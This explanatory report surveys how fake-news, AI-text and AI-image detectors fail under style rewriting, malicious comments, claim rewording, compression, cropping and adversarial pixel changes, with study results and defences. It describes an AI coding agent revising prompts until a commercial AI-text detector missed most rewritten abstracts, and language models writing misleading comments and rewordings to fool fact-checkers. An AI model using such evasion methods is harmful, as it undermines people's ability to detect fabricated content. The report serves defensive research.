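During training, MANTIS looks for the rewriting that the classifier currently handles worst. It computes a loss for each version, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Suppose that probability is 0.9 for the original article, 0.8 for the newspaper version and 0.2 for the attention-seeking version, with the other four rewritings somewhere in between. The first three losses are 0.105, 0.223 and 1.609. MANTIS picks the attention-seeking version and combines its loss with that of the original:

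total loss = λ × (loss on the original) + (1 − λ) × (loss on the worst rewriting)

With λ = 0.75, the value used for PolitiFact, the total is 0.48. The classifier changes slightly to reduce this total, and a different version of the article may be the worst the next time it comes up.

For the test, false articles were rewritten to seem respectable (newspaper style, neutral emotion, public-information framing), and true articles were rewritten in the opposite way. The table gives each detector's accuracy on unaltered articles and the share of its correct verdicts that at least one of the three changes overturned. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

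| Detector | PolitiFact, unaltered | PolitiFact, overturned | GossipCop, unaltered | GossipCop, overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 89.9% | 17.1% | 74.3% | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no special training | 81.1% | 24.7% | 60.2% | 9.6% |
| SheepDog | 87.8% | 16.5% | 76.3% | 8.6% |
| AdSent | 90.0% | 8.6% | 79.4% | 12.9% |
| MANTIS | 93.7% | 7.5% | 78.6% | 5.1% |

The PolitiFact test set has only 90 articles, so AdSent and MANTIS differ by less than one article in overturned verdicts. GossipCop gives better evidence because its test set has 1,584 articles. On it, MANTIS judged about 75% of articles correctly in all four versions (its worst-case accuracy), compared with about 70% for SheepDog. DeepSeek's low share of overturned verdicts on GossipCop doesn't show that it is robust, because it is right only 60% of the time and so has few correct verdicts that could be overturned.

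Training on the worst rewriting along with the original articles did not lower F1 on unaltered text. F1 was 93.5% on PolitiFact and 78.6% on GossipCop, compared with 93.0% and 77.7% for the same model trained only on the originals. Leaving the originals out of the training lowered F1 by three to four points. Checking an article with MANTIS also takes little computing, because all the rewriting happens before training. In a test on Chinese posts, MANTIS needed about ten minutes on one graphics processor and AdSent needed 14 hours.

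MANTIS did worse on changes it had not trained on. Its PolitiFact accuracy stayed at 90% or above for each of its own three dimensions, but fell to between 82.2% and 88.9% on SheepDog's four publisher-style attacks. The version trained on English celebrity news was right on only 61.3% of unaltered Chinese posts from the social network Weibo. Style-robust training removes a misleading cue, but a MANTIS classifier still has no evidence about the dam and must rely on whatever else in the text correlates with falsehood.

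### Comments that change the verdict

Some detectors also read the comments under a story, because readers sometimes notice that it is false. An adversary can therefore influence the verdict without changing the article. *CogniDir* (Tong, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studies three kinds of malicious comment, using the example of a true report that a local health bureau had recorded no new respiratory cases that week. One comment makes up a figure for hidden cases (fact distortion). Another argues that the data must be fake because officials still recommend masks (logical confusion). A third cites a friend at the hospital who knows of concealed deaths (emotional manipulation).

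The researchers had three language models write such comments for two Weibo collections and an English one, RumourEval-19, and added them to the real comments. On the older Weibo collection, the F1 score of GenFEND, an existing detector that uses comments, fell from 91.5% to 57.8%. GenFEND now labelled as fake 36% of the true stories it had judged correctly, and as real 48% of the false stories it had caught. Malicious comments can therefore discredit a genuine report as well as protect a false one. Emotional manipulation was the most effective of the three kinds of comment across the collections.

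CogniDir is a detector trained on these comments. After each round of training, it computes a weakness score s for each kind of comment from its accuracy and confidence on that kind. It then sets the share of each kind in the next round:

share = (s + 1) / (sum of s + 1 over the three kinds)

If the scores were 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, the shares would be 28%, 32% and 40%. But each article gets only six comments, so the paper's rounding rule would still give two of each kind. The scores would have to differ much more to change that split. Tong and colleagues nevertheless report that F1 was 9 to 12 points lower with a different weighting rule, which is hard to explain from the formula.

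On the three collections, this training raised CogniDir's F1 under attack from 79.2%, 72.8% and 55.2% to 94.5%, 94.7% and 81.2%. Its effect on ordinary comments is unknown, because the researchers report no score for the trained detector without an attack. On the newer Weibo collection, the trained detector's F1 under attack was higher than the untrained detector's on ordinary comments (93.6%). The trained detector may have learned to recognise the writing habits of the comment generators, a possibility Tong and colleagues also raise. When a single model wrote all the comments, F1 on RumourEval-19 under attack reached 92.4%, ten points above the score without an attack, so they switched to a mixture of three models. The test comments still came from the same three models as the training comments, and the researchers did not test the detector thoroughly on comments from other models or from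 people.

### Rewording a claim for a fact-checker that searches

A search-enabled fact-checker writes search queries from a claim, gathers pages and has a language model reach a verdict. Because it looks for evidence, it should be less sensitive to tone than a classifier, but its searches still depend on how the claim is worded. *DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how far rewording alone can mislead such systems.

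Their rewordings interfere with different stages of fact-checking. Some replace the names and keywords that a search depends on. Others add true but irrelevant material or convoluted grammar that can confuse the reasoning. Others turn one simple fact into a chain of facts, so a mistake about any one of them can make the verdict wrong. The language model GPT-4o wrote the rewordings and revised them after seeing how a stand-in fact-checker responded, so the adversary never needed to query the real targets. Automatic checks, with human review of borderline cases, rejected rewordings that changed the meaning.

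The researchers used 1,642 real claims, about half of them true. Accuracy fell most for DEFAME, from 78.7% to 53.7%. It fell from 77.5% to 61.9% for HiSS and from 66.1% to 51.1% for LEMMA, which was also in the DriftBench test. The new rewordings succeeded on 19% to 31% of claims, compared with 4% to 12% for older tricks such as misspellings and look-alike letters.

When the researchers switched off the check on meaning during the revisions, slightly more verdicts changed (43.3% instead of 42.1%), but the share of valid successes fell from 36.6% to 23.1%, because many rewordings no longer made the same claim. Counting every changed verdict would have overstated the weakness.

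The stand-in fact-checker was right on 90.5% of the original claims, partly because its search often found published fact-checks of exactly those claims. Rewording a claim can stop the search from finding them. A user who restates the claim in plain words before submitting it may fix this, but an automated service that copies the text of a post will not. Ou and colleagues propose training the language model on pairs of original and reworded claims, and checking the search queries and sources before the verdict. They tested neither defence, so we don't know how much either would help or whether it would make the fact-checker worse on ordinary claims.

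### Written by AI is a different question from false

Some services also estimate whether a language model wrote the text, but this gives little evidence of whether the text is true. A person can write the false story about the dam without a chatbot, and a newsroom can use one to tidy an accurate report. A service that adds an "AI-written" score to its falsehood score will penalise the accurate report and may miss the false one. Evidence of AI authorship is useful for other purposes, such as finding undisclosed AI use or a campaign that produces articles in bulk.

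Detection is fragile even as a test of authorship. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) tested Pangram, a commercial detector, on scientific abstracts rewritten by a language model, and Pangram flagged 96% of them. An AI coding agent then repeatedly revised the rewriting instructions, using Pangram's verdicts as feedback. Pangram flagged 27% of the abstracts rewritten with the revised instructions.

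An ordinary detector stays fixed after release until its makers retrain it, so an adversary can keep trying until something passes. The researchers instead propose test-time adaptation, in which the detector keeps learning from the unlabelled texts that users submit. This relies on texts from the same model or disguising tool resembling one another. In one version, the detector has a set of texts that people certainly wrote and a batch of unlabelled ones. It searches for a rule that accepts all the known human texts as human and as few of the unlabelled ones as possible. If two rules both accept every known human text, but one accepts 60 of 100 unlabelled texts and the other accepts 40, the detector chooses the second. If people wrote 40 of the 100, that rule can separate the human texts from the machine-written ones perfectly.

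This detector caught 93.3% of the disguised text. The researchers then repeated the contest, attacking each new detector in turn. In the final round, the adapting detector caught 99% of the AI-written sentences, while a conventional classifier retrained on all earlier disguises caught 49.2%. A new disguise can still beat the adapting detector until the detector has received enough examples, so the earliest disguised texts may get through.

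The published accuracies imply that the adapting detector wrongly flagged about 10% of human sentences in the final round, roughly the same as the conventional classifier. Pangram wrongly flagged almost no human abstracts, but it judged whole abstracts, which is easier than judging single sentences. On a news site where people write most of the text, a 10% false positive rate would make the correct detections hard to find among the false alarms.

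Detectors also lose accuracy when nobody is attacking them. After OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Pangram flagged only 34% of the abstracts that model wrote, though Pangram's detection improved greatly after an update in May. Human writing also changes over time. A conventional classifier trained on abstracts from 2010 wrongly flagged 14% of human sentences from that year and 27% of those from 2020, while the rate for a detector that adapts stayed at about 10%.

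No method can succeed if AI and human writing become indistinguishable. Ren and colleagues express this as a limit on balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on human and AI text:

balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + TV) / 2

The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart human and AI writing are. It is the largest difference between the probability that a human text falls in some group of texts and the probability that an AI text does. If TV is 1, perfect detection is possible. If it is 0.2, no detector can exceed 60% accuracy, and if it is 0, no detector can do better than chance. In the experiments, human and AI texts were still almost perfectly separable when a detector had suitable training data, but Raghavan told Zewe in an interview for MIT News, "It isn't entirely clear if this will be a solvable problem."

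The study's main results all concern scientific abstracts and may not hold for news articles. The study also leaves out texts that people and AI wrote together, which are common in newsrooms. In the contest, AI had written three-quarters of the sentences in the unlabelled batch. Further tests suggest that much smaller amounts would be enough, but a small service may still receive too few similar texts to learn from. Learning from submissions also lets an adversary poison the data by submitting texts chosen to teach the detector the wrong rule. The researchers acknowledge this risk but did not test it.

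## Recompressing, resizing and cropping the picture

A forensic detector examines a picture's pixels, and many of the pixel changes that reduce its accuracy most happen to ordinary pictures online. Phones, websites and messaging apps save pictures as JPEG files, shrink them and crop them. These changes rarely make a viewer suspicious, and an adversary may only need to post the picture for them to happen.

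### How JPEG discards fine detail

JPEG keeps photograph files small by storing coarse patterns accurately and fine patterns roughly, because people rarely notice small errors in fine detail.

The encoder usually separates brightness from colour first. It then cuts the picture into blocks of 8×8 pixels and converts the 64 pixel values in each block into 64 frequency coefficients. One coefficient represents the block's average brightness. Each of the others measures how strongly the block contains a particular wave pattern, from a slow change across the block to an alternation between one pixel and the next. This conversion loses almost no information.

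The loss comes from rounding. The encoder divides each coefficient c by a step size q and stores the nearest whole number. A program that opens the file multiplies that number by q again:

recovered value = q × round(c / q)

Step sizes are generally larger for fine patterns. Lowering the quality setting, which usually goes up to 100, makes the steps larger still.

Suppose a generator leaves a faint, regular pattern in its pictures. In this invented example, the pattern's coefficient is 7 in a block of a generated picture and 1 in a similar block of a genuine photograph.

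| Step size | Generated picture, coefficient 7 | Genuine photograph, coefficient 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7/4 = 1.75, rounds to 2, recovered as 8 | 1/4 = 0.25, rounds to 0, recovered as 0 |
| 16 | 7/16 = 0.44, rounds to 0, recovered as 0 | 1/16 = 0.06, rounds to 0, recovered as 0 |

A quantization step of 4 preserves the difference between the two coefficients, but a step of 16 rounds both to 0, and no later processing can recover which one was 7.

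Some of the trace may survive elsewhere in the picture. In a block with strong texture, the trace can push a coefficient across a rounding boundary. With a step of 16, a coefficient of 22 is rounded to 16, but if the trace adds 7, the resulting 29 is rounded to 32. A picture of 1,024×1,024 pixels has 16,384 blocks, and a detector that has learned to find these remnants can add them up across many blocks.

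### Why detectors depend on that detail

Many generators build a small internal version of a picture and enlarge it, which leaves regular relations between neighbouring pixels. NPR, a widely tested detector from 2024, looks for these relations. Other detectors learn similar local traces from their training pictures. *Effective Synthetic Image Detection via Noise Residual Clustering* (2026) reports that heavy compression hurt detection more for pictures from Midjourney than for those from an older type of generator. The suggested reason is that Midjourney, a diffusion model, leaves its traces mostly in fine patterns, which JPEG rounds most coarsely. (A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise step by step.)

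Shrinking a picture has a similar effect because it merges neighbouring pixels. If a generator leaves a row of pixels with the values 100, 104, 100, 104, averaging each pair gives 102, 102. A smooth row of 102s in a genuine photograph gives the same result. Enlarging the picture again doesn't bring the alternation back.

An experiment in *GlobalForge* (2026) supports this explanation. A detector trained on pieces cropped from pictures lost about 8.8 points of balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on genuine and on generated pictures) when tested on resized pictures. A version trained on resized pictures lost almost none. Resizing keeps the content and layout of a picture, so the first detector must have relied on fine detail.

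Platforms process innocent pictures in the same way. They compress and resize uploads to save bandwidth and storage, according to *Bridging the Gap* (2025), a study of video deepfakes on social networks. *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* (2025) describes a typical sequence of format conversion, resizing, enhancement and JPEG compression. But *Stego Battlefield* (2026), which tested several platforms by uploading ten pictures to each and downloading them again, found that X and Instagram added no compression. The sample is tiny, and platforms can change their processing at any time. A service still can't treat compression as a sign of deception, because it would flag a large share of ordinary users' photographs.

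### How much accuracy detectors lose

Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, built the benchmark AIGIBench to test detectors under realistic conditions. They retrained 11 detectors on pictures from two older generators and tested them on 25 collections, each with equal numbers of genuine and AI-made pictures. They repeated the test after compressing the pictures at JPEG quality 50, and again after shrinking them to half size and enlarging them to their original size. The table shows the results for six of the detectors.

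| Detector | Fakes caught, unaltered | Fakes caught, JPEG quality 50 | Fakes caught, halved and re-enlarged | Genuine accepted, unaltered | Genuine accepted, JPEG quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPDetection | 71.5% | 33.0% | 66.6% | 73.3% | 91.1% |
| AIDE | 67.0% | 1.5% | 27.4% | 88.1% | 98.9% |
| FreqNet | 66.4% | 1.4% | 63.1% | 65.9% | 99.5% |
| SAFE | 63.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% | 96.8% | 100.0% |
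| NPR | 41.9% | 0.2% | 34.3% | 93.8% | 100.0% |
| CNNDetection | 11.6% | 17.2% | 1.8% | 98.2% | 94.3% |

After compression, eight of the 11 detectors caught at most 1.5% of the fakes. They accepted almost every picture, genuine or fake, so someone who looked only at the false positive rate would conclude that compression had improved them. CNNDetection was the exception, and it caught few fakes in any condition.

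CLIPDetection's loss is partly due to its threshold. Its average precision, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell only from 75.6% to 71.6%. It still ranked fakes above genuine pictures nearly as well as before, but its scores had fallen below the threshold. Where the amount of compression is known, a service could adjust the threshold to match. SAFE's average precision fell from 82.6% to 48.7%, and guessing gives about 50% on this test, so changing the threshold wouldn't help.

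*DailyBench* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) retrained 14 detectors on pictures from Qwen-Image, a recent generator. It then tested them at three quality levels on pictures from seven other recent generators, including Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT-Image 2. The table gives the accuracy of five of the detectors, where guessing would score 50%. Quality 50 is heavy compression, and FPD is the paper's own detector.

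| Detector | Unaltered | JPEG quality 90 | JPEG quality 75 | JPEG quality 50 | Strongest blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPD | 96.0% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 88.7% | 94.8% |
| LTD | 92.8% | 93.2% | 93.4% | 78.3% | 77.7% |
| B-Free | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.4% | 85.1% | 70.2% |
| NPR | 89.0% | 88.6% | 77.7% | 67.8% | 87.5% |
| DDA | 84.0% | 83.9% | 77.9% | 57.1% | 81.1% |

These five lost almost nothing at quality 90, but between 7 and 27 points at quality 50. B-Free resisted compression fairly well but lost more than 20 points to blur, while NPR did the opposite. Blur also removes fine detail, so lost detail can't fully explain why JPEG hurts NPR. The marks that JPEG adds, such as visible edges between its 8×8 blocks, probably contribute.

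These detectors had been retrained. Before retraining, detectors that scored 91% to 96% on an older benchmark, GenImage, scored only 52% to 79% on the new generators. Retraining helped far less with local edits, where an AI tool repaints one region or replaces an object in a genuine photograph. Even without compression, no retrained detector exceeded 63.2% balanced accuracy on those edits. *SDiFL* (2025) reports that all the tools it compared for locating the edited part of a picture also lost accuracy after Facebook, Weibo, WeChat or WhatsApp had processed the pictures.

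*Learning Continuous Source Responses for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) introduces a detector called CuRe and tests it under even heavier compression, down to quality 30. It compares CuRe with four other detectors on 20 AIGIBench collections of fully generated pictures, without retraining any detector for the alterations. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Detector | Unaltered (quality 100) | JPEG quality 70 | JPEG quality 50 | JPEG quality 30 | Half size | Enlarged 1.5 times |
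|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuRe | 92.8% | 92.7% | 91.7% | 90.4% | 92.2% | 92.9% |
| GAPL | 91.3% | 85.8% | 81.9% | 74.7% | 92.7% | 85.7% |
| DDA | 85.0% | 77.2% | 74.2% | 70.5% | 75.4% | 86.9% |
| UnivFD | 74.7% | 73.2% | 70.6% | 64.8% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| DRCT | 73.4% | 71.1% | 67.7% | 64.7% | 63.1% | 68.3% |

GAPL is only 1.5 points behind CuRe on unaltered pictures but almost 16 points behind at quality 30, so a buyer who compared only the unaltered scores would think the two detectors were nearly equal. The researchers chose the test for their own method, and balanced accuracy doesn't show whether GAPL missed more fakes or flagged more genuine pictures. CuRe also did less well on RealChain, a collection that includes pictures degraded by several steps in a row, where it scored 79.7% against GAPL's 62.8%.

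### Documents, and pictures that people forward

Fabricated receipts, tables and screenshots raise the same problem, as did the fake arrest records that circulated in Minneapolis. *TextRich* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors, without retraining them, on 6,109 such pictures made by GPT-Image-2 and 5,986 real ones. Four caught between 8% and 17% of the fakes. The fifth, NPR, caught 81% and wrongly flagged only 3% of the real pictures. After compression at quality 65, however, it caught almost none of the fakes in any of the six categories. Shrinking the pictures reduced its performance moderately, and blurring them barely affected it.

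The uncompressed result may overstate how well NPR detects generated pictures, because those were all PNG files, which lose no detail, while some of the real ones were JPEGs. But NPR wasn't simply recognising the format, since it missed nearly all the generated tables, which were also PNGs.

Laboratory compression is a simplified version of what happens when people forward a picture. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sent 10,000 genuine and 10,000 generated pictures through eight platforms, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Facebook and X, forwarding each picture between two and six times. Afterwards, 14 of the 17 detectors they tested caught fewer fakes, and SAFE's detection rate fell by 97 percentage points. DRCT's rate fell only from 93.5% to 92.8%, and it accepted 95.1% of the genuine pictures after forwarding. All but one of the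 detectors had received extra training on pictures from the same dataset, so a service that faces unfamiliar material should expect worse results.

The researchers also printed pictures or displayed them on a screen, then scanned or photographed the result. DRCT's rate fell to 64.3%. DIRE, a detector that the platforms had not impaired, went from catching 89.7% of the fakes to catching 1.4%. Vision-language models also lost accuracy under both treatments, although GPT-4o had beaten 16 of the 17 detectors on the original pictures.

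### When the file format gives the answer away

Robustness scores can also mislead because of how researchers assembled the test pictures. In GenImage, one of the most widely used collections, the genuine pictures are JPEG files and the generated ones are PNG files. A detector can therefore score well by recognising traces of JPEG compression rather than signs that AI made the picture.

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, examined how this affects detectors that need no training on labelled pictures. One kind passes a picture through an autoencoder, a model that turns a picture into a compact code and then rebuilds it. Generated pictures tend to be rebuilt with smaller errors than genuine ones, so a small error counts as evidence that a picture is AI-generated. The test used 800 genuine and 700 generated pictures from GenImage.

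One version of this detector appeared to improve under compression, with AUROC rising from 74.0% on the original files to 76.2% at quality 50. Zhou and Wang attribute this to the genuine pictures having already been through JPEG, so that another round changed them less than it changed the fakes. When they saved every picture as JPEG at quality 95 before applying the heavier compression, the apparent gain halved, from 2.2 points to 1.1. Almost all of the remaining gain came from one old generator, BigGAN, whose small, enlarged pictures reacted unusually to compression. A second version, which measured the rebuilding error with a different model, lost accuracy as expected, from 83.5% to 77.5%.

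The correction changed the scores on uncompressed pictures by a point or less, so in this audit the format difference distorted the estimate of robustness much more than the headline accuracy. The way the software prepared pictures changed the scores more. For BigGAN, the second version scored 91.1% when it resized pictures first and 52.8% when it kept their original resolution. For Midjourney, it scored 83.4% with resizing and 98.9% at the original resolution. The audit covers only 1,500 pictures and no recent generators, but differences of this size can reverse a ranking of detectors.

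Trained detectors can learn the confound directly, and then compressing a fake makes it look genuine to them. *Stay-Positive* (Rajan and Lee, 2025) traced this problem in two existing detectors to genuine training pictures that had been compressed with WEBP, another web format, and later saved as PNG. The PNG files kept the marks of WEBP compression, while the generated training pictures had none. The detectors learned to treat these marks as a sign of a genuine photograph, so they were worse at catching fakes compressed with WEBP. When Rajan and Lee trained a detector without those genuine pictures, the problem shrank. One of the two detectors had also learned to associate downsizing with genuine pictures, because its training procedure had shrunk large photographs.

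A high score on unprocessed files may therefore come partly from the files' history. Testers can reduce this risk by processing genuine and generated pictures the same way, and by reporting results with and without that processing.

### Cropping a watermarked picture

Cropping leaves the remaining pixels unchanged unless the software also recompresses the file. Local traces can therefore survive there, and many forensic detectors already crop every picture to fit their input size. Watermarks may be more vulnerable to cropping, because their decoders may need a signal spread over a large part of the picture.

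In July 2026 Meta released a preview of a tool that checks for Content Seal, the watermark in pictures from its generator Muse Image. Reuters tested the tool on 40 of these pictures and reported the results in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images* (2026). The tool recognised all 40 originals, but missed 22 of them (55%) after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size. Because the sample is small, the true miss rate for similar pictures could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%.

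Meta's website had said that the tool could identify its pictures even after cropping. The company told Reuters that the tool was a preview, and that the watermark is designed to survive common edits but heavy cropping may destroy the signal. Cropping away half or more of a picture is heavy, but people routinely do it to fit a phone screen or focus on one face. The forger of a political picture would lose little by cropping it to show only the politician.

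Siwei Lyu, who researches image forensics at the University at Buffalo, told Reuters that resizing, heavy compression and editing can also weaken a watermark, depending on its design. Sarah Barrington, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that catching even 90% of cases would be much better than catching none. Her argument is reasonable if users understand what a negative result means. Someone who took "no watermark found" to mean "genuine" would have been wrong about 22 of the 40 cropped pictures. The Reuters test covered only one generator and one kind of edit, and it gives no false positive rate because it included no genuine photographs.

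A service can reduce this risk by running a forensic detector alongside the watermark check, since cropping and compression may not defeat both. None of these tests ran both checks on the same altered pictures, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Which defences help

The most obvious defence is to train a detector on compressed, resized and blurred copies, so that it learns traces that survive. CNNDetection's usual training data includes blurred and compressed copies, which may explain why it was the only AIGIBench detector that caught more fakes after compression, though it still caught only 17.2%. *GlobalForge* cites evidence that such training works poorly for kinds of damage that the training left out. AIGIBench found little benefit from altering the training pictures, but it used rotation, colour changes and masking, and tested on unaltered pictures, so its result is a poor guide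 to whether training on compressed copies helps.

CuRe changes the training task instead. Its developers first saved the generated training pictures as JPEG files to match the genuine ones, which removes the easiest shortcut. They then blended genuine pictures with generated ones and trained the model to estimate what fraction of each blend was generated. Blending two genuine pictures also changes the model's internal representation, so the developers kept only the 128 of its 1,024 dimensions that change mainly with the share of generated content, and trained a simple classifier on those. The strong results under compression suggest that this works, though the developers haven't shown how much each step contributes.

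**Ignoring features of genuine photographs.** Rajan and Lee's remedy targets detectors that treat marks such as WEBP compression as proof that a picture is genuine. In the last layer of many detectors, each feature has a strength h, which is never negative, and a weight w. The detector adds up the products of strength and weight, plus a constant b:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

A positive total means "generated", so a feature with a negative weight can only push the verdict towards "genuine". Suppose a generator trace has weight 2, WEBP marks have weight −3 and the constant is −1. A fresh fake with a trace of strength 2 and no WEBP marks scores 2×2 − 1 = 3, and the detector flags it. Compression halves the trace and adds WEBP marks of strength 1, so the score falls to 2 − 3 − 1 = −2 and the detector misses the fake. If the weight on WEBP marks were 0, the score would be 2 − 1 = 1 and the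 detector would still flag the fake.

Rajan and Lee retrained the last layer and reset every negative weight to zero. This raised one detector's average precision from 74.6% to 94.2% on processed pictures from the generator FLUX. It also helped with genuine photographs that AI had partly repainted, because the untouched areas no longer counted as evidence that the picture was real. The method can't help when compression has erased the trace completely. In the example, a trace of strength 0 gives a score of −1, so the fake still passes. The method also doesn't remove false signs of AI. When the researchers enlarged 500 genuine photographs, the detector still rated them as more likely to be fake.

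**Using larger-scale cues.** GlobalForge discourages a detector from relying on neighbouring pixels. It divides the picture into patches, smooths the model's features across them, and makes each patch draw its evidence from distant patches. It also trains the model to represent a clean picture and a degraded copy similarly. The developers tested it on seven kinds of damage and on chains of up to five, and report an average balanced accuracy of 85.8%.

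Their test of JPEG compression alone is not very informative, probably because the compression was too mild. It changed the score of almost every detector by less than a point, including GAPL, which lost 16.6 points in the CuRe comparison. The blur test is more informative. One version of GlobalForge fell from 89.3% to 70.0%, while another, apparently built on a newer general vision model, fell only from 87.8% to 84.7%. The underlying model seems to matter a great deal, perhaps as much as the new training method.

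Haque, Murshed and colleagues (2026), in *FAIR*, found that training a detector with larger-scale cues can make it less accurate on heavily compressed pictures. During training, they gave existing detectors extra information about how a picture divides into large regions, and removed it before use. This raised the accuracy of one detector, PatchCraft, by 18.6 points at JPEG quality 95, but made it less accurate than the original at quality 50. The researchers attribute this to false edges that heavy compression creates around JPEG's 8×8 blocks, which a detector that has learned to rely on structure can mistake for part of the scene. A second detector, AIDE, improved at every quality level.

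Average scores can hide such failures. *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) introduces a detector with the best mean accuracy over 14 kinds and strengths of damage, 92.1% against 91.7% for GAPL and 90.6% for DDA. But it is less accurate than both when pictures are shrunk to half size or JPEG quality drops below 80. An adversary can choose the kind of damage, so buyers need the result for each kind.

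A service could also recompress every upload before checking it, so that all pictures end with the same processing step. That would remove some differences between file formats, but it can't restore traces that earlier compression erased, and it may erase more. Light compression also weakens adversarial examples, although *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarially altered fakes generally still pass.

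## Small changes computed to mislead the detector

Ordinary compression, resizing and cropping weaken a forensic detector's evidence as a side effect. An adversary can also calculate a change to the pixels solely to move the detector's score. The resulting image, called an adversarial example, may look identical to the original to a viewer.

### How a change too small to see can move a score

Finding an adversarial example is an optimisation problem, which researchers write roughly like this:

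choose x′ to maximise L(f(x′), y), with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The original picture is x, the altered copy is x′, the detector's output for that copy is f(x′), and the correct label is y. The loss L, which MANTIS also used in training, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the detector gives to the correct label. If a detector gives a generated picture a 95% chance of being AI-made, the loss is 0.05. If it gives the altered copy only a 5% chance, the loss is 3.0. Training adjusts the model to lower this loss, while an adversary alters the picture to raise it. The limit ε caps how much each pixel can change, and researchers usually set it to a few percent of the brightness range.

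Small changes can have a large effect because a picture has so many pixels. Suppose a simple detector multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Random noise that moves each pixel up or down by one brightness level mostly cancels out, and the total typically shifts by about 1. If an attacker instead lowers every pixel with a positive weight by one level and raises every pixel with a negative weight by one level, every change lowers the total, which falls by 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. Real detectors are more complicated, but they behave roughly like a weighted sum for very small changes, so someone who has the model can calculate which direction to move each pixel.

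An adversary can use the same formula to evade detection, by raising the loss when x is a generated picture, or to cause a false alarm, by raising it when x is a genuine photograph.

An adversary without a copy of the target model can compute the change on a substitute detector and then try it on the target. This transfer attack often succeeds because detectors that share training pictures, or a general vision model such as CLIP, learn to rely on similar traces. In a query attack, the adversary submits slightly different copies of a picture to the target and uses its outputs to estimate which changes help. This doesn't require a similar detector, but it takes many submissions, which an operator can limit or notice.

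### Five attacks on four detectors

Many earlier studies attacked clean laboratory files, so it wasn't clear whether such small changes would survive an upload to a social network. *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (Mavali, Ricker and colleagues, 2024) tested this, and the results below come from a 2026 version of the paper.

They attacked four detectors. UnivFD is a simple classifier that uses CLIP's description of a picture. Two others are versions of DRCT, which learns from genuine pictures paired with copies rebuilt by a diffusion model. One version is based on CLIP and the other on a convolutional network, an older design that combines information from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The fourth, Corvi, is a convolutional network that keeps more fine detail than usual.

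The 1,500 test pictures came in equal numbers from three collections, each half genuine and half AI-made. The AI-made pictures in Synthbuster came from an early version of the generator Stable Diffusion, whose output the detectors had been trained on. People had mistaken those in Chameleon for photographs, and those in the third collection came from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The researchers used four transfer attacks and one query attack, and never included the target detector among the substitutes. They tested the altered pictures without degradation, after moderate degradation resembling a social media upload (shrinking to three-quarters size, then JPEG at quality 50), and after heavy degradation (blur, shrinking to half size, JPEG at quality 20 and added noise). The table gives the average AUROC of the four detectors.

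| Attack | No degradation | Moderate degradation | Heavy degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 80.1% | 66.6% |
| One substitute | 48.8% | 57.6% | 56.5% |
| Several substitutes together | 0.1% | 16.4% | 50.0% |
| Several substitutes, with random resizing during the calculation | 0.0% | 1.5% | 28.2% |
| One ready-made pattern added to every picture | 7.6% | 41.0% | 52.8% |
| Queries to the target | 73.8% | 65.7% | 57.1% |

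The strongest attack, Diverse Input, reduced the average AUROC from 87.5% to about zero, meaning that the detectors ranked almost every genuine picture as more suspicious than every fake. The AUROC fell this far because the researchers altered both kinds of picture, making fakes look genuine and genuine pictures look fake. Altering only the fakes would have lowered it less, but nearly all of them would still have evaded the detectors. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the detectors judged only 1.1% of the attacked pictures correctly. Since half the pictures were fakes, they caught at most about 2% of the fakes.

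Heavy degradation weakened the attack, but it also weakened the detectors. On degraded pictures, their AUROC was 66.6% without an attack and 28.2% under the strongest one. The 28.2% figure is uncertain because separate results for the three collections, in an appendix, average about 43.5%, but both figures are worse than guessing. For undegraded pictures, the appendix gives 2.0% instead of 0.0%, which makes no practical difference.

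A detector that copes well with compression may still be easy to attack. Heavy degradation lowered UnivFD's score only from 91.4% to 89.7%, while the convolutional version of DRCT fell from 85.6% to 46.8%. A buyer who tested only for compression would choose UnivFD, but under the strongest attack it scored 0.1%, or 6.0% when the attacked images were also moderately degraded.

The choice of substitute also mattered. A change calculated on the CLIP-based version of DRCT reduced UnivFD, which also uses CLIP, to 18.0%, while one calculated on the convolutional version reduced it only to 80.5%. Using several substitutes helps because the change can't depend on the quirks of a single model. Random resizing during the calculation favours changes that still work after the image is resized.

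The strongest attack also changed the pictures the most. It scored 41 out of 100 for similarity to the original, on a scale that combines five automatic measures, compared with 59 for the attack using several substitutes without random resizing and 82 for the query attack. The researchers judge the pictures visually convincing, but automatic measures can't show whether viewers would notice the difference. They also found that smaller changes were nearly as effective for most of the attacks, so operators can't rely on visible damage to reveal an attack.

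### The commercial detector Hive

Hive sells a widely used detection service and keeps its model private. Mavali and colleagues used the four academic detectors to calculate changes to pictures, then submitted the altered pictures through Hive's free web page. They used 200 pictures because the page limits how many a visitor can check.

Hive's average AUROC fell from 98.9% to 76.6%. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of genuine pictures, the share of fakes it detected fell from 99% to 30%. The researchers informed the company before publication, which confirmed that the results were valid.

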